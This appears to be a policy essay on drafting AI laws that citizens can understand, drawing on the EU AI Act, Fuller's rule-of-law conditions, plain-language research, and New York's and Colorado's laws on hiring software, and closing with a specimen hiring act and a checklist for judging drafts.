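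The first review under the AI Act gives a rough test of clause (3). If the clause had applied and the Commission had published its findings in August 2025, a proposal to ban AI that makes sexual images without consent would have been due by the end of September, and a vote by the end of December, a few weeks before the Grok scandal. The clause wouldn't have guaranteed a ban, though. Most governments had seen no need for new prohibitions that spring, so the Commission might have published its reasons for doing nothing. The Parliament would then have had those reasons when the images appeared.

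## Keeping the law understandable to ordinary citizens

Yearly reviews, schedules that a regulator can amend and published reasons help a law keep up with technology, but they also give citizens more to find and read. A woman who wants to know whether her benefits office's chatbot is high-risk under the AI Act would start with a law that originally had 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes. She would need the version with the amendments of July 2026, which added provisions numbered 4a and 5(1a), and then the guidelines on classification. When the European Commission proposed those amendments, it listed twelve further sets of guidance it was preparing, on subjects from "substantial modification" to the Act's overlap with data protection law.

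### What flexibility costs the reader

A legislature can put detail in the statute, use broad words, or leave the detail to other documents.

| Drafting choice | What it achieves | What it costs citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the statute | Specialists can work out exactly what to do | The text is long, and parts of it go out of date |
| Broad wording | The text is short and lasts | Nobody can be sure what it requires in a particular case |
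| Detail in annexes, guidelines and technical standards | A regulator can update it quickly | Citizens don't know that the documents exist |

Some of these difficulties are unavoidable. A law that treats a spam filter, an exam scorer and a medical device differently has to describe the differences somewhere, and somebody has to rewrite the descriptions as the technology changes. But the legislature can decide who needs to read them. The maker of exam software needs the technical requirements, while a pupil needs to know that software marked her exam and whom to ask for a second opinion.

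Legislators can avoid convoluted sentences, scattered documents, and rights that depend on facts the citizen can't check. One such right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Someone whose benefits claim was rejected can't tell whether they have this right without knowing how the benefits office's software is classified. The law could instead give the right to anyone seriously affected by a decision that software helped to make.

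### Why citizens should be able to understand the law

Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules must meet certain conditions to count as law. *Declaring Law* (2025) lists these conditions: rules must be general, public, prospective (meaning they don't punish past conduct), clear, free of contradictions, fairly stable and possible to obey, and officials must apply them as announced.

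Fuller illustrated the conditions with an imaginary king, Rex, who fails at lawmaking in eight ways. Rex eventually produces a clear and consistent code, but it takes so long that it is already out of date. He then amends it daily, and his subjects complain that a law that changes every day is worse than none. A legislature regulating AI faces a similar problem. Fuller thought that a complete failure on any of the eight conditions meant there was no law, but that partial failures were a matter of degree. A drafter can therefore accept some instability in a compute threshold in exchange for stability in the rules that citizens rely on.

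Fuller's condition that rules be public applies to technical standards too. European standards bodies normally sell their standards, including the harmonised ones. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission was wrong to refuse two non-profit groups access to four harmonised standards, including some on toys. The court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that citizens have an overriding interest in seeing them. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act's harmonised standards.

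Fuller's deeper argument was that judging people by rules they couldn't have known disrespects their capacity to plan their own lives. There is also an argument from equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) explains that access to law means both that people can find out what it requires and that they can use its institutions to protect themselves. A software company can pay somebody to read twelve sets of guidelines, but a tenant rejected by its software usually can't. The third argument is about consent, since voters can hardly approve or reject a law on AI if neither they nor the journalists they read can work out what it does.

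Simple laws can also be dangerous. According to the encyclopedia, Montesquieu observed that despots tend to have very simple laws, and that complicated laws and procedures can protect people from those in power. A law saying "The regulator may ban any AI it dislikes" would be easy to understand but would protect no one from the regulator. Conditions on a regulator's emergency powers make a law longer, but they protect even people who never read them.

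### The view that nobody reads statutes

Many lawyers would reply that it hardly matters whether statutes are readable, because citizens never open them. People learn the speed limit from road signs and their holiday entitlement from an employer or a union. In the evaluation of *JudgmentLens* (2026), a tool that helps people read court judgments, 11 of the 16 participants said they almost never read long legal or other complex documents. The sample was tiny and recruited through social media, but the result is unsurprising. On this view, citizens need a few clear rights and a place to complain, and can leave the rest to specialists.

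This is mostly right about technical requirements. Ordinary citizens don't benefit from reading the required format for logging a system's errors. But the unions, newspapers and advice centres that explain the law to the public need a text they can follow without paying a law firm. If they can't understand it, they may have to rely on explanations from the companies it regulates.

A right to complain also helps people only if they know that something has happened. A tenant rejected by biased software receives a refusal that could just as easily have come from a landlord with too many applicants. For her right to complain to be useful, the law therefore has to make sure she learns about the software.

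### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, draws a distinction that helps identify which parts of a law citizens need to know about. Conduct rules tell the public how to behave, and decision rules tell officials how to deal with people. In an example he borrows from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, "Let no man steal" is addressed to everybody, and the instruction to hang convicted thieves is addressed to the judge.

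Dan-Cohen imagines the public and officials in two soundproof rooms, where lawmakers can send each a separate message. This solves an old problem about people who commit crimes under threat. Lawmakers tell the public only that crime is forbidden, so the law deters as strongly as it can. They tell judges not to punish somebody who gave in to a threat that the judges might have given in to themselves. In reality, people can hear both messages, and knowing about the defence may weaken the ban. But Dan-Cohen thinks the separation is partly real, since officials are more likely than the public to hear some messages, and that the law sometimes exploits this. He calls this "selective transmission", and takes care not to endorse it.

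He limited his claims to criminal law, but his thought experiment also works as a drafting exercise. Drafters of an AI law would need to add a room for companies.

| Provision | Citizens | Companies | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine has to identify itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where to complain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The wording and size of the notice | No | Yes | Yes |
| The compute threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
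| How to calculate a fine | No | Only the maximum | Yes |

The provisions marked "yes" for citizens belong at the front of the statute, in ordinary words. The others can be as technical as they need to be. All of them should still be public, because the marking only affects where a provision goes and how it is worded.

Giving the public one rule and officials another is more dangerous in an AI law than Dan-Cohen's example suggests. He notes that hardly anyone complains when officials punish them less than the published rule led them to expect. But suppose a regulator privately decides not to fine firms with fewer than 20 employees for the first two years. Those firms' customers would then rely on protection that officials aren't enforcing. The firms' lawyers, who talk to the regulator, may well find out long before the customers do. A drafter should therefore require the regulator to publish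 its enforcement priorities, even if doing so loses some deterrence.

### What makes legal language hard

The psychologists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson have tested how much of the difficulty of legal texts comes from the writing rather than the ideas. MIT News' *Objection* reports that they compared contracts totalling 3.5 million words with newspapers, film scripts and academic papers, then gave non-lawyers differently worded contract passages with the same meaning. The largest obstacle was centre-embedding, which means putting a clause in the middle of a sentence, so that the reader has to remember the beginning until the end. An AI law might say, "A provider, being any person who develops an AI system or has one developed and sells it under that person's own name, must register." This is easier to read as two sentences: "A provider must register. A provider is anyone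 who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under their own name." Unusual words such as "lessee" also made the contracts harder to understand, but the passive voice and capital letters did not.

Lawyers also find legalese harder to remember than plain language. *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, from MIT News, describes a later experiment in which over 100 lawyers recalled about 45% of contract passages written in legalese and more than 50% of the plain versions. Non-lawyers had recalled about 38% of the legalese and between 45% and 50% of the plain versions. Non-lawyers reading plain language therefore did at least as well as lawyers reading legalese, though they still forgot at least half. Another group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as better and equally enforceable.

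Adams (2023), a specialist in drafting contracts, argues in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the experiment with lawyers exaggerated the contrast between legalese and simple passages. One of its "legalese" passages used the phrase "inter se", which he found in only 21 of the contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator over 60 days. He considers the "simple" version ordinary legalese. He also objects that two versions with the same meaning are bound to be equally enforceable, so asking lawyers whether they are proves nothing. These are fair criticisms of the lawyers' ratings, but they don't explain away the gains in recall. If the simple passages were still fairly legalistic, plain ones might have improved recall even more.

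In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) investigated why people write laws in convoluted sentences. They asked 200 Americans to write either a law against a crime, such as arson or drunk driving, or a story about somebody who commits it. Centre-embedding appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in the laws and 5.8% of those in the stories. Since stories differ from laws in many ways, a second experiment with 80 people compared laws with a tour guide's description of the same laws for foreign visitors. Centre-embedding appeared in 54.6% of the sentences in the laws and 25.7% of those in the descriptions. The researchers conclude that people use convoluted sentences to give a law an air of authority, much as spells use rhyme. The second comparison may overstate the effect of authority, because a tour guide also has reason to keep sentences simple for foreigners.

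In their first experiment, participants had to add new details to half of the texts after finishing a draft. These texts were not significantly more convoluted than the ones written in one go. This result is mildly encouraging for laws that are updated often, but a single revision by the same author is very different from ten years of amendments by committees. The earlier study of lawyers had left copying and editing old contracts as the most plausible explanation for legalese, so it is still unclear whether repeated editing makes laws more convoluted.

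Telling drafters to write plainly doesn't seem to have worked. *So much for plain language* compared about 225 million words, covering every law that the US Congress passed from 1951 to 2009. Jargon, centre-embedding (placing one clause in the middle of another) and the other features that make laws hard to read have not meaningfully declined since the American government began its campaign for plain language in the 1970s, and some have become more common.

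### When specialists can't tell which rules apply

Plain sentences don't help citizens understand a law if its categories are unclear. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, but couldn't clearly classify the remaining 40%, even though the people sorting them knew both the law and the technology.

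The study is out of date, because legislators changed the classification rules before they adopted the Act. They added the exemption for listed systems that pose little risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. But the exemption creates its own uncertainty, because "narrow" is a matter of judgement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note, explains that the exemption never covers profiling. It adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, and a maker can't escape the category by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms if its marketing promotes them.

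The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the Commission hadn't adopted a final version by 20 November. The note still describes classification as the central issue for most businesses. If companies with lawyers find classification hard, citizens shouldn't have to work it out before they can use a right.

### A short charter, one text and one desk

A legislature could open the statute with a one-page charter of citizens' rights and put the technical duties in annexes, using the layers of permanent and changeable provisions described earlier. The AI Act, by contrast, places the right to complain in Article 85 and the right to an explanation in Article 86, after dozens of articles about companies and authorities.

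The main objection to a charter is that it may be just a slogan. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set out five readable principles but bound nobody. A charter in a statute is more than a slogan only if a court can enforce it. The statute must also say that the charter prevails over any annex that contradicts it, since otherwise a regulator could remove a right by changing a definition in an annex. This rule makes companies a little less certain that following an annex is enough. A drafter could reduce the risk to them by letting courts correct the annex for the future without fining firms that relied on it.

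Citizens and advisers also need one up-to-date text of each law. An EU amending act consists mostly of instructions to insert or replace words. The EU publishes consolidated versions on its website with the changes worked in, but labels them as documentation without legal effect. Making the consolidated version official would cost little, though somebody would have to check it carefully, because a typing error would become law.

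A single complaints desk would spare people from having to work out which authority to contact. The AI Office supervises most systems built on their maker's own model or into very large platforms and search engines, and national authorities supervise most of the others. A woman with a complaint about a chatbot on a shop's website would therefore have to know who trained its model to know where to write. The law should let her write to any desk in her own country, treat the complaint as filed that day, and give the desk ten days to find the right authority. Complaints could stall there, so the desk should also have to tell her who has her case and when to expect an answer. The Commission's existing AI Act Service Desk is a website that helps people navigate the rules, but it doesn't solve this problem.

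### Testing the wording on people

Governments test road signs on drivers, and they could test statutes on citizens. The United States already has many laws on readability. Mankoff (2026) and co-authors, who studied disability organisations that write plain-language material for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, found that this work takes specialised expertise. Formulas are cheaper. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) 

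warns that surface scores can hide serious errors. Its example is a summary of a statute that gives the general rule on inheritance correctly but leaves out an exception that matters to a particular family.

Mankoff's subjects rely on trained judgement, while Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested whether software could simplify statutes. Legislators have mostly chosen simpler tools. According to Cude (2024), in *Readability Standards in State Insurance Laws*, 240 American laws on readability or plain language applied to insurance in 2023. Some set a score based on the number of syllables, words and sentences, some ban features such as double negatives, and others ask only for text that is "clear and coherent". These scores don't measure vagueness, so a rule such as "employers must use hiring software fairly" would pass.

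A better test is to have people apply the draft. A parliament could give 200 adults one version of a clause and another 200 a second version, then ask both groups to decide the same eight cases. If the first group gets 65% of answers right and the second gets 80%, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since it would typically shift it by only about four points. The cases should include some that experts find easy and some that depend on future technology. If lawyers also disagree about a case, the problem is the policy, and rewording won't fix it. The sample should include people who read with difficulty, because an average score can hide their mistakes.

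### Software that explains the law, or makes it personal

A tenant could describe her situation to an AI assistant, in her own language and at any hour, and ask what her rights are without reading the statute. But she might get a confident answer that leaves out the exception that decides her case. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot for businesses was telling employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Some also promote AI as a way to simplify the law itself, and one state has claimed to have used it to eliminate a third of its code. Hariri and Ho tested AI models with questions built from a US Department of Labor publication that teams of lawyers update every year. They found the models useful for preliminary research, but far less accurate than what has been promised for automatic simplification.

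These results date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably do better. But even if an assistant is very accurate, the law needs a rule for people who rely on its wrong answers. If 2 million people a year ask an official assistant about the law and it is wrong 1% of the time, 20,000 people get bad advice. The law should exempt from fines anyone who follows the official assistant's answer in good faith, and the government should bear the cost of the assistant's mistakes. Private assistants raise another problem, because a citizen may ask a company's chatbot about her rights against that company.

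In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that legislatures would set only general aims, and that software would turn these into precise instructions, called "microdirectives", for each person at each moment. For example, a driver would see a speed limit suited to her experience, the traffic and the rain, instead of one limit set for the road. The law would give drivers a clear rule to follow while keeping the flexibility of a general standard for the legislature.

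Microdirectives would satisfy Fuller's demand for clarity but make several of his other requirements harder to meet. Two neighbours could have different duties, and neither could look up the other's, so unequal treatment would be hard to notice. The instructions could also change by the minute. The software would need to know a great deal about everybody. Voters could judge only the law's aim, although most of the important choices would be built into the software. Microdirectives seem most defensible for traffic, where the aim is fairly uncontroversial and people can see the results. They are much less suitable for deciding who may refuse a tenant. Personalised explanations are safer than personalised duties, because everyone can still check an explanation against one public text.

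### Rewriting the duty to disclose an AI

The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI is a good candidate for restating in one plain sentence for citizens. Article 50(1) takes more than sixty words to state it. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious in the circumstances to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The paragraph binds the provider, so a citizen who reads it doesn't learn what a shop using a chatbot owes her.

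A plainer first draft might read, "Anyone who uses a machine to speak or write to you must tell you so." Read literally, that covers telephones and word processors. Limiting it to machines that act "in a person's place" excludes those, but the maker of a companion chatbot could argue that the chatbot replaces nobody, since no person would chat all night for €10 a month. The invented version below depends instead on who chooses the words.

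A law on telling people when they are dealing with a machine could put their rights in its main text and the detailed rules in a schedule that the regulator may change. The main text could say, "If a machine chooses the words that it says or writes to you, whoever runs it must tell you at the start that it is a machine. If you ask whether you are dealing with a machine, the answer must be true. If nobody tells you, you can complain to any complaints desk." Under the schedule, the notice in a written chat would have to come before the first message and be in the same language, and a machine on a call would have to give it in its first sentence. The maker would have to set the machine to give these notices and could not let its customers switch them off. A machine that contacts another machine would have to send the notice in the format of the listed technical standard, and the receiving machine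 would have to pass it on to its user.

The citizen's part avoids the term "AI system", so citizens needn't know whether a program "infers" its outputs within the meaning of Article 3(1). As a result, some simple scripted programs will also have to identify themselves, but that is a small burden. The next table shows whether both parts work for a system that can do most of what an office worker does.

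| Situation | Citizen's part | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A shop replaces its simple chatbot with a very capable general assistant | Applies without change | Applies without change |
| A neighbour's AI agent phones to sell a bicycle | The neighbour has the duty | Paragraph (c) makes the agent do it automatically |
| A bank's agent negotiates with a customer's agent, and the customer sees only a summary | The bank must still tell the customer | Works only because of paragraph (d) |
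| An AI works with a team for months and attends its video meetings | "At the start" is too weak for people who join later | Needs a new paragraph on repeated notices |
| A worker approves 600 machine-written replies an hour | Unclear | Gives no answer |

The worker in the last row has six seconds for each reply. A company could argue that the worker is writing to the customer, and the customer could argue that the machine chose the words. The regulator shouldn't settle this in the Schedule, because the answer decides whether people have the right at all. The legislature could add to paragraph (1) that it applies "even if a person approves the words first", though that would also cover a colleague who asks an AI assistant to draft an email and then reads it carefully. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a person's involvement doesn't settle a similar question. A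 drafter could exempt the colleague by adding an exception for messages that the sender has read and takes responsibility for.

The Act's exception for obvious cases would work less well over time. If most people come to assume that any message from a company is written by a machine, companies could argue that the exception always applies, and the duty would disappear without anyone amending the law. The citizen's version leaves the exception out.

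A law that requires companies to tell people when a machine wrote a message could stay clear even as the notices become less useful. Someone who receives 60 messages a day, 5% of them from machines, sees three notices and may pay attention to them. If machines write 90%, she sees 54 and will probably ignore them, as people ignore cookie banners. Companies would still obey the law, but the notices would no longer help her decide whom to trust. By then she would gain more from a right to reach a person when a decision matters to her, and from a penalty for companies that falsely claim a person wrote to her. The legislature could include both from the beginning, since neither depends on how capable the machine is.

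## A worked example: a law on AI in hiring, tested against three futures

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell job applicants about some hiring software. Colorado will do so from January 2027 unless a court blocks the requirement. Both laws have had problems, for different reasons.

### New York City's audit law

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible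 discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city department that enforces it defined this phrase narrowly, and many speakers disputed the definition at a hearing in January 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview and CV 30% each, but not to one that uses the same software and gives the interview 40% and the score 30%.

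For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered, and outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score. Employers also had a reason not to publish, since the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a bad result could lead to a much more expensive discrimination claim.

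A longer search didn't find many more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They also found that missing data made many results unreliable. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.82, which looks acceptable. But if the tool also rejected 30 women who didn't state their sex, the true ratio is 0.63.

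The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, though applicants rarely knew that software had assessed them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* mentions inconsistent handling of complaints, poor records and few investigations started by the department itself. The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

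Better enforcement alone wouldn't fix the law, because an inspector who visited the second employer in the example would find nothing unlawful. Research that Gerchick and colleagues cite found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law required yearly impact assessments and reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The legislature delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and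 Polis signed it on 14 May.

The 2024 law failed mainly for political reasons. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists fears of overregulation, the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws, and the EU's decision to postpone its own duties. Businesses also complained about the law's breadth, so its wording probably contributed. But nobody had to comply with the law, so its failure doesn't show whether its duties would have worked.

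Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about something such as a job, a home or a loan. An employer must tell applicants about the software beforehand and explain a rejection in plain language within 30 days. Rejected applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature funded 0.4 of a full-time post for this, at $46,190 for the first year.

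The law gives firms 60 days to correct most violations before the attorney general can sue, but that grace period expires on 1 January 2030. This is an unusual use of an expiry date, because the law becomes stricter if legislators do nothing. The attorney general's duty to report on enforcement each January is in the same subsection, so it will expire too, after only two reports.

Colorado has tried to close New York's loophole. Under the October draft of its rules, if a manager saw a ranking and made a decision that matched it, the law would presume that the ranking influenced the decision unless the employer proved otherwise. This would apply even if the manager had also interviewed every candidate (National Law Review, *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026). At a hearing on 26 October, some participants wanted the test to be whether the manager really relied on the software (Legal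 500, *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate*, 2026).

The state adopted its final rules on 19 November, 43 days before the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) had asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapted. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law and may now challenge its replacement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to do so, and the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. As of early December 2026, the law is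 therefore complete, but it is uncertain when Colorado can start enforcing it.

### A specimen law

The following text is an illustration, not a model for enactment. It borrows from both laws and leaves out penalties, definitions and the creation of a regulator.

> **Hiring Software Act (illustration)**
>
> (1) *Scope.* This Act applies to employers that use software to score, rank or reject job applicants, however much weight they give the result. Clauses 5 and 6 also apply to the software's maker.
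>
> (2) *General duty.* An employer must take reasonable care that the software does not put anyone at an unfair disadvantage.
>
> (3) *Listed duties.* Reasonable care includes:
>
> (a) comparing each year the share of applicants of each sex, ethnic group and age group that the software favours; and
>
> (b) letting anyone the software helped to reject have a trained recruiter reconsider the application.
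>
> (4) *Notice to applicants.* Before people apply, the employer must tell them that it uses such software. If the employer rejects them, it must tell them how to ask for a person to reconsider.
>
> (5) *Trigger.* The maker of a product sold for hiring must have an independent tester check it for bias every year if employers use it on more than 10,000 applications a year.
>
> (6) *Incident report.* An employer or maker that has good reason to believe that the software has rejected people because of a fault or bias must tell the regulator within 15 days.
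>
> (7) *Power to amend.* The regulator may change the number in clause 5 and the groups in clause 3(a), with six months' notice. Only the legislature may change anything else.
>
> (8) *Review and expiry.* By 1 March each year, the regulator must publish an assessment of this Act. Within 60 days it must propose a change or explain why none is needed. Clause 5 expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

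The words "however much weight they give the result" remove the choice that New York left to employers. They also broaden the law, so an employer that sorts a spreadsheet by exam mark must comply because it is using software to rank people. Colorado exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. That is sensible, but it adds a definition for employers to argue about.

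### Three futures

The law was written for **a tool that only ranks applications**, and almost all of it works in this case. Clause 3(a) is the weak point, because small employers can't distinguish moderate bias from chance.

**A recruiter uses a general assistant to rank applicants.** As in the earlier case, the recruiter pastes applications into an office assistant that its maker never meant for hiring. The employer still has duties, because clause 1 depends on how the employer uses the software. But the employer may not know what the recruiter did, and if so, it won't notify applicants or record whom the assistant favoured. The maker has no testing duty under clause 5, however many recruiters do the same.

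Colorado's law is less clear about this case. It excludes software that answers questions in ordinary language if a usage policy forbids using it for important decisions and the software isn't marketed, configured "or intended by a person" for them. The maker can meet the policy condition with one sentence in its terms. A lawyer for the applicants could argue that the recruiter is also "a person" and plainly intended the ranking. Even if that argument succeeded, the maker would have no duty to give the employer information about a use it had never offered, so the employer would have to explain the rejection largely without the maker's help.

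**An agent that runs recruitment.** An employer dismisses its last recruiter and tells a general AI agent to find an accountant for under €50,000 a year. The agent writes the advert, searches online profiles, approaches thirty people, interviews them by video and makes an offer. Most of the people it considered never applied, so clause 1 doesn't protect them and the employer doesn't have to inform them under clause 4. Clause 3(b) requires a trained recruiter, and the employer no longer has one.

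Human review could become harder to get in Colorado in the same situation. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the availability of qualified staff among the factors that decide whether a review is commercially reasonable. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters could therefore more easily justify refusing a review, though it would need specific evidence.

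The table marks each clause, and where a clause stretches or fails, the word in brackets gives the kind of failure (coverage, category or duty, as described at the start). Clauses 7 and 8 set out procedures, so their marks depend on whether somebody could use them to repair the other clauses in time.

| Clause | Ranking tool | General assistant | Recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Holds | Holds | Stretches (coverage): people who never applied |
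| 2. General duty | Holds | Holds | Holds, but nobody knows what "reasonable care" requires |
| 3. Listed duties | Stretches (duty): too few applicants at small firms | Stretches (duty): the employer has no records | Fails (duty): no recruiter |
| 4. Notice | Holds | Stretches (duty): the employer may not know | Stretches (coverage): people who never applied |
| 5. Trigger | Holds | Fails (category): not sold for hiring | Fails (category): not sold for hiring |
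| 6. Incident report | Holds | Stretches (duty): patterns are hard to notice | Stretches (duty): nobody looks for faults |
| 7. Power to amend | Holds | Stretches: can't extend clause 5 to the maker | Stretches: can't replace the recruiter |
| 8. Review and expiry | Holds | Holds | Stretches: too slow |

The general duty lasts best, but mostly because it demands so little that is definite. Clauses 3 and 5 are the weakest.

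### From the first signal to a binding change

Suppose the Act is in force in 2029, and a rejected applicant asks for a recruiter to reconsider. The employer replies that it has no recruiters. The legislature takes eight months to amend clause 3, about as long as the EU took to amend its AI Act, and gives employers six months to prepare.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
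| The employer tells the applicant that it has no recruiter | 10 April 2029 | |
| The regulator publishes its next yearly assessment | 1 March 2030 | 325 |
| The regulator proposes a change | 30 April 2030 | 60 |
| The legislature passes it | 30 December 2030 | 244 |
| Employers must comply | 30 June 2031 | 182 |

The whole process takes 811 days. At the pace assumed earlier, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The slowest step is the wait for the yearly assessment, during which the regulator does not have to do anything. An applicant who complained in February could have shortened that wait to a few weeks, so the delay depends partly on luck. The process would take longer if the regulator were late, as the European Commission was with its first yearly review.

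Requiring a review to start within 90 days of a serious complaint would cut the total to 576 days and make the legislature the slowest step. Legislators can move much faster once they agree. Colorado's replacement bill went from introduction to signature in 13 days, but that was two years after the governor had voiced his reservations.

### Revising the two weakest clauses

The new versions avoid assuming that a recruiter exists or that the maker's sales material determines how people use a product.

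> (3) *Listed duties.* Reasonable care includes:
>
> (a) telling the regulator every year which products the employer used and how many people of each sex, ethnic group and age group they selected and rejected; and
>
> (b) having a competent person with the power to change the result make a fresh decision about anyone the software helped to reject. An employer with no such person on its staff must hire one from outside.
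>
> (5) *Trigger.* The regulator must publish a list of products that employers used on more than 10,000 people in the past year. Starting three months after a product joins the list, its maker must have an independent tester check it for bias every year, even if the maker did not intend it for hiring.

Clause 3(a) now lets the regulator pool the figures from small employers. Under clause 3(b), the employer in the third future would have to arrange a review from the first day, without waiting 811 days for an amendment. The cost seems bearable, since 50 half-hour reviews by an outside reviewer charging €40 an hour would cost €1,000. The October draft of Colorado's rules also allowed external reviewers. If automation eventually left nobody who knew how to assess an accountant, this clause would fail as well.

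Makers of general assistants will object that clause 5 puts a duty on them because of how strangers use their product. The objection has some force, but only the maker can change the model, and it can avoid the duty by making its assistant refuse to rank applicants. With the list, makers know exactly when the duty starts. They couldn't know this under the first version, because they can't count the applications that recruiters paste into a chat. The list's accuracy depends on employers finding out and admitting that their staff use such assistants. Some won't, so the regulator would have to check a sample of employers.

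The two clauses grow from 65 words to 117, and the Act from about 240 words to about 290. Clause 3(b), which matters most to a rejected applicant, grows from 14 words to 35. It is also less clear, because people will disagree more about who is "competent" than about who is a trained recruiter. The employer must also file a new yearly report, and some applicants won't want to state their ethnic group, so missing data, which weakened New York's audits, will remain a problem.

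Neither revision helps the people an agent looked at online but never contacted. An agent might scan 100,000 profiles to fill one job, and notifying everyone would be absurd. Ordinary discrimination law still protects them in principle, but they are unlikely to learn that they have a claim.

### A checklist for judging any draft

A reader can put these questions to any bill on AI, whether or not it concerns hiring.

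1. Could two firms that use the same software in nearly the same way have different duties because they describe their procedures differently? If so, expect most to choose the description with fewer duties.
2. Who has each duty if the maker never intended the use? If the answer is "only the user", can the user get the information it needs to comply?
3. Cross out every person the draft takes for granted, such as a recruiter, doctor or supervisor. Which duties become impossible, and does the draft require somebody to replace that person?
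4. Does the draft set a minimum result, or only require firms to publish one?
5. For each number, who counts, from which records, and could a firm stay below it by renaming or dividing something?
6. How would a person harmed by a violation learn of it? If enforcement depends on complaints, somebody must tell that person enough to complain.
7. How many officials will enforce the law, and how many reports can each of them read in a year?
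8. How much time do firms have between the final text, including secondary legislation, and the first duty?
9. Invent one plausible change in the technology and write down the date of each step from the first signal to a binding amendment. Which step is slowest, and can the regulator do anything useful in the meantime?
10. What happens if nobody acts on a review or an expiry date? Check what else is in the same subsection and would expire with it.
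11. Can somebody without legal training find the right that concerns them on the first page, and apply it correctly to an invented case?
12. Will anybody collect figures before the duties begin, so that a later reader can tell whether the law changed anything?
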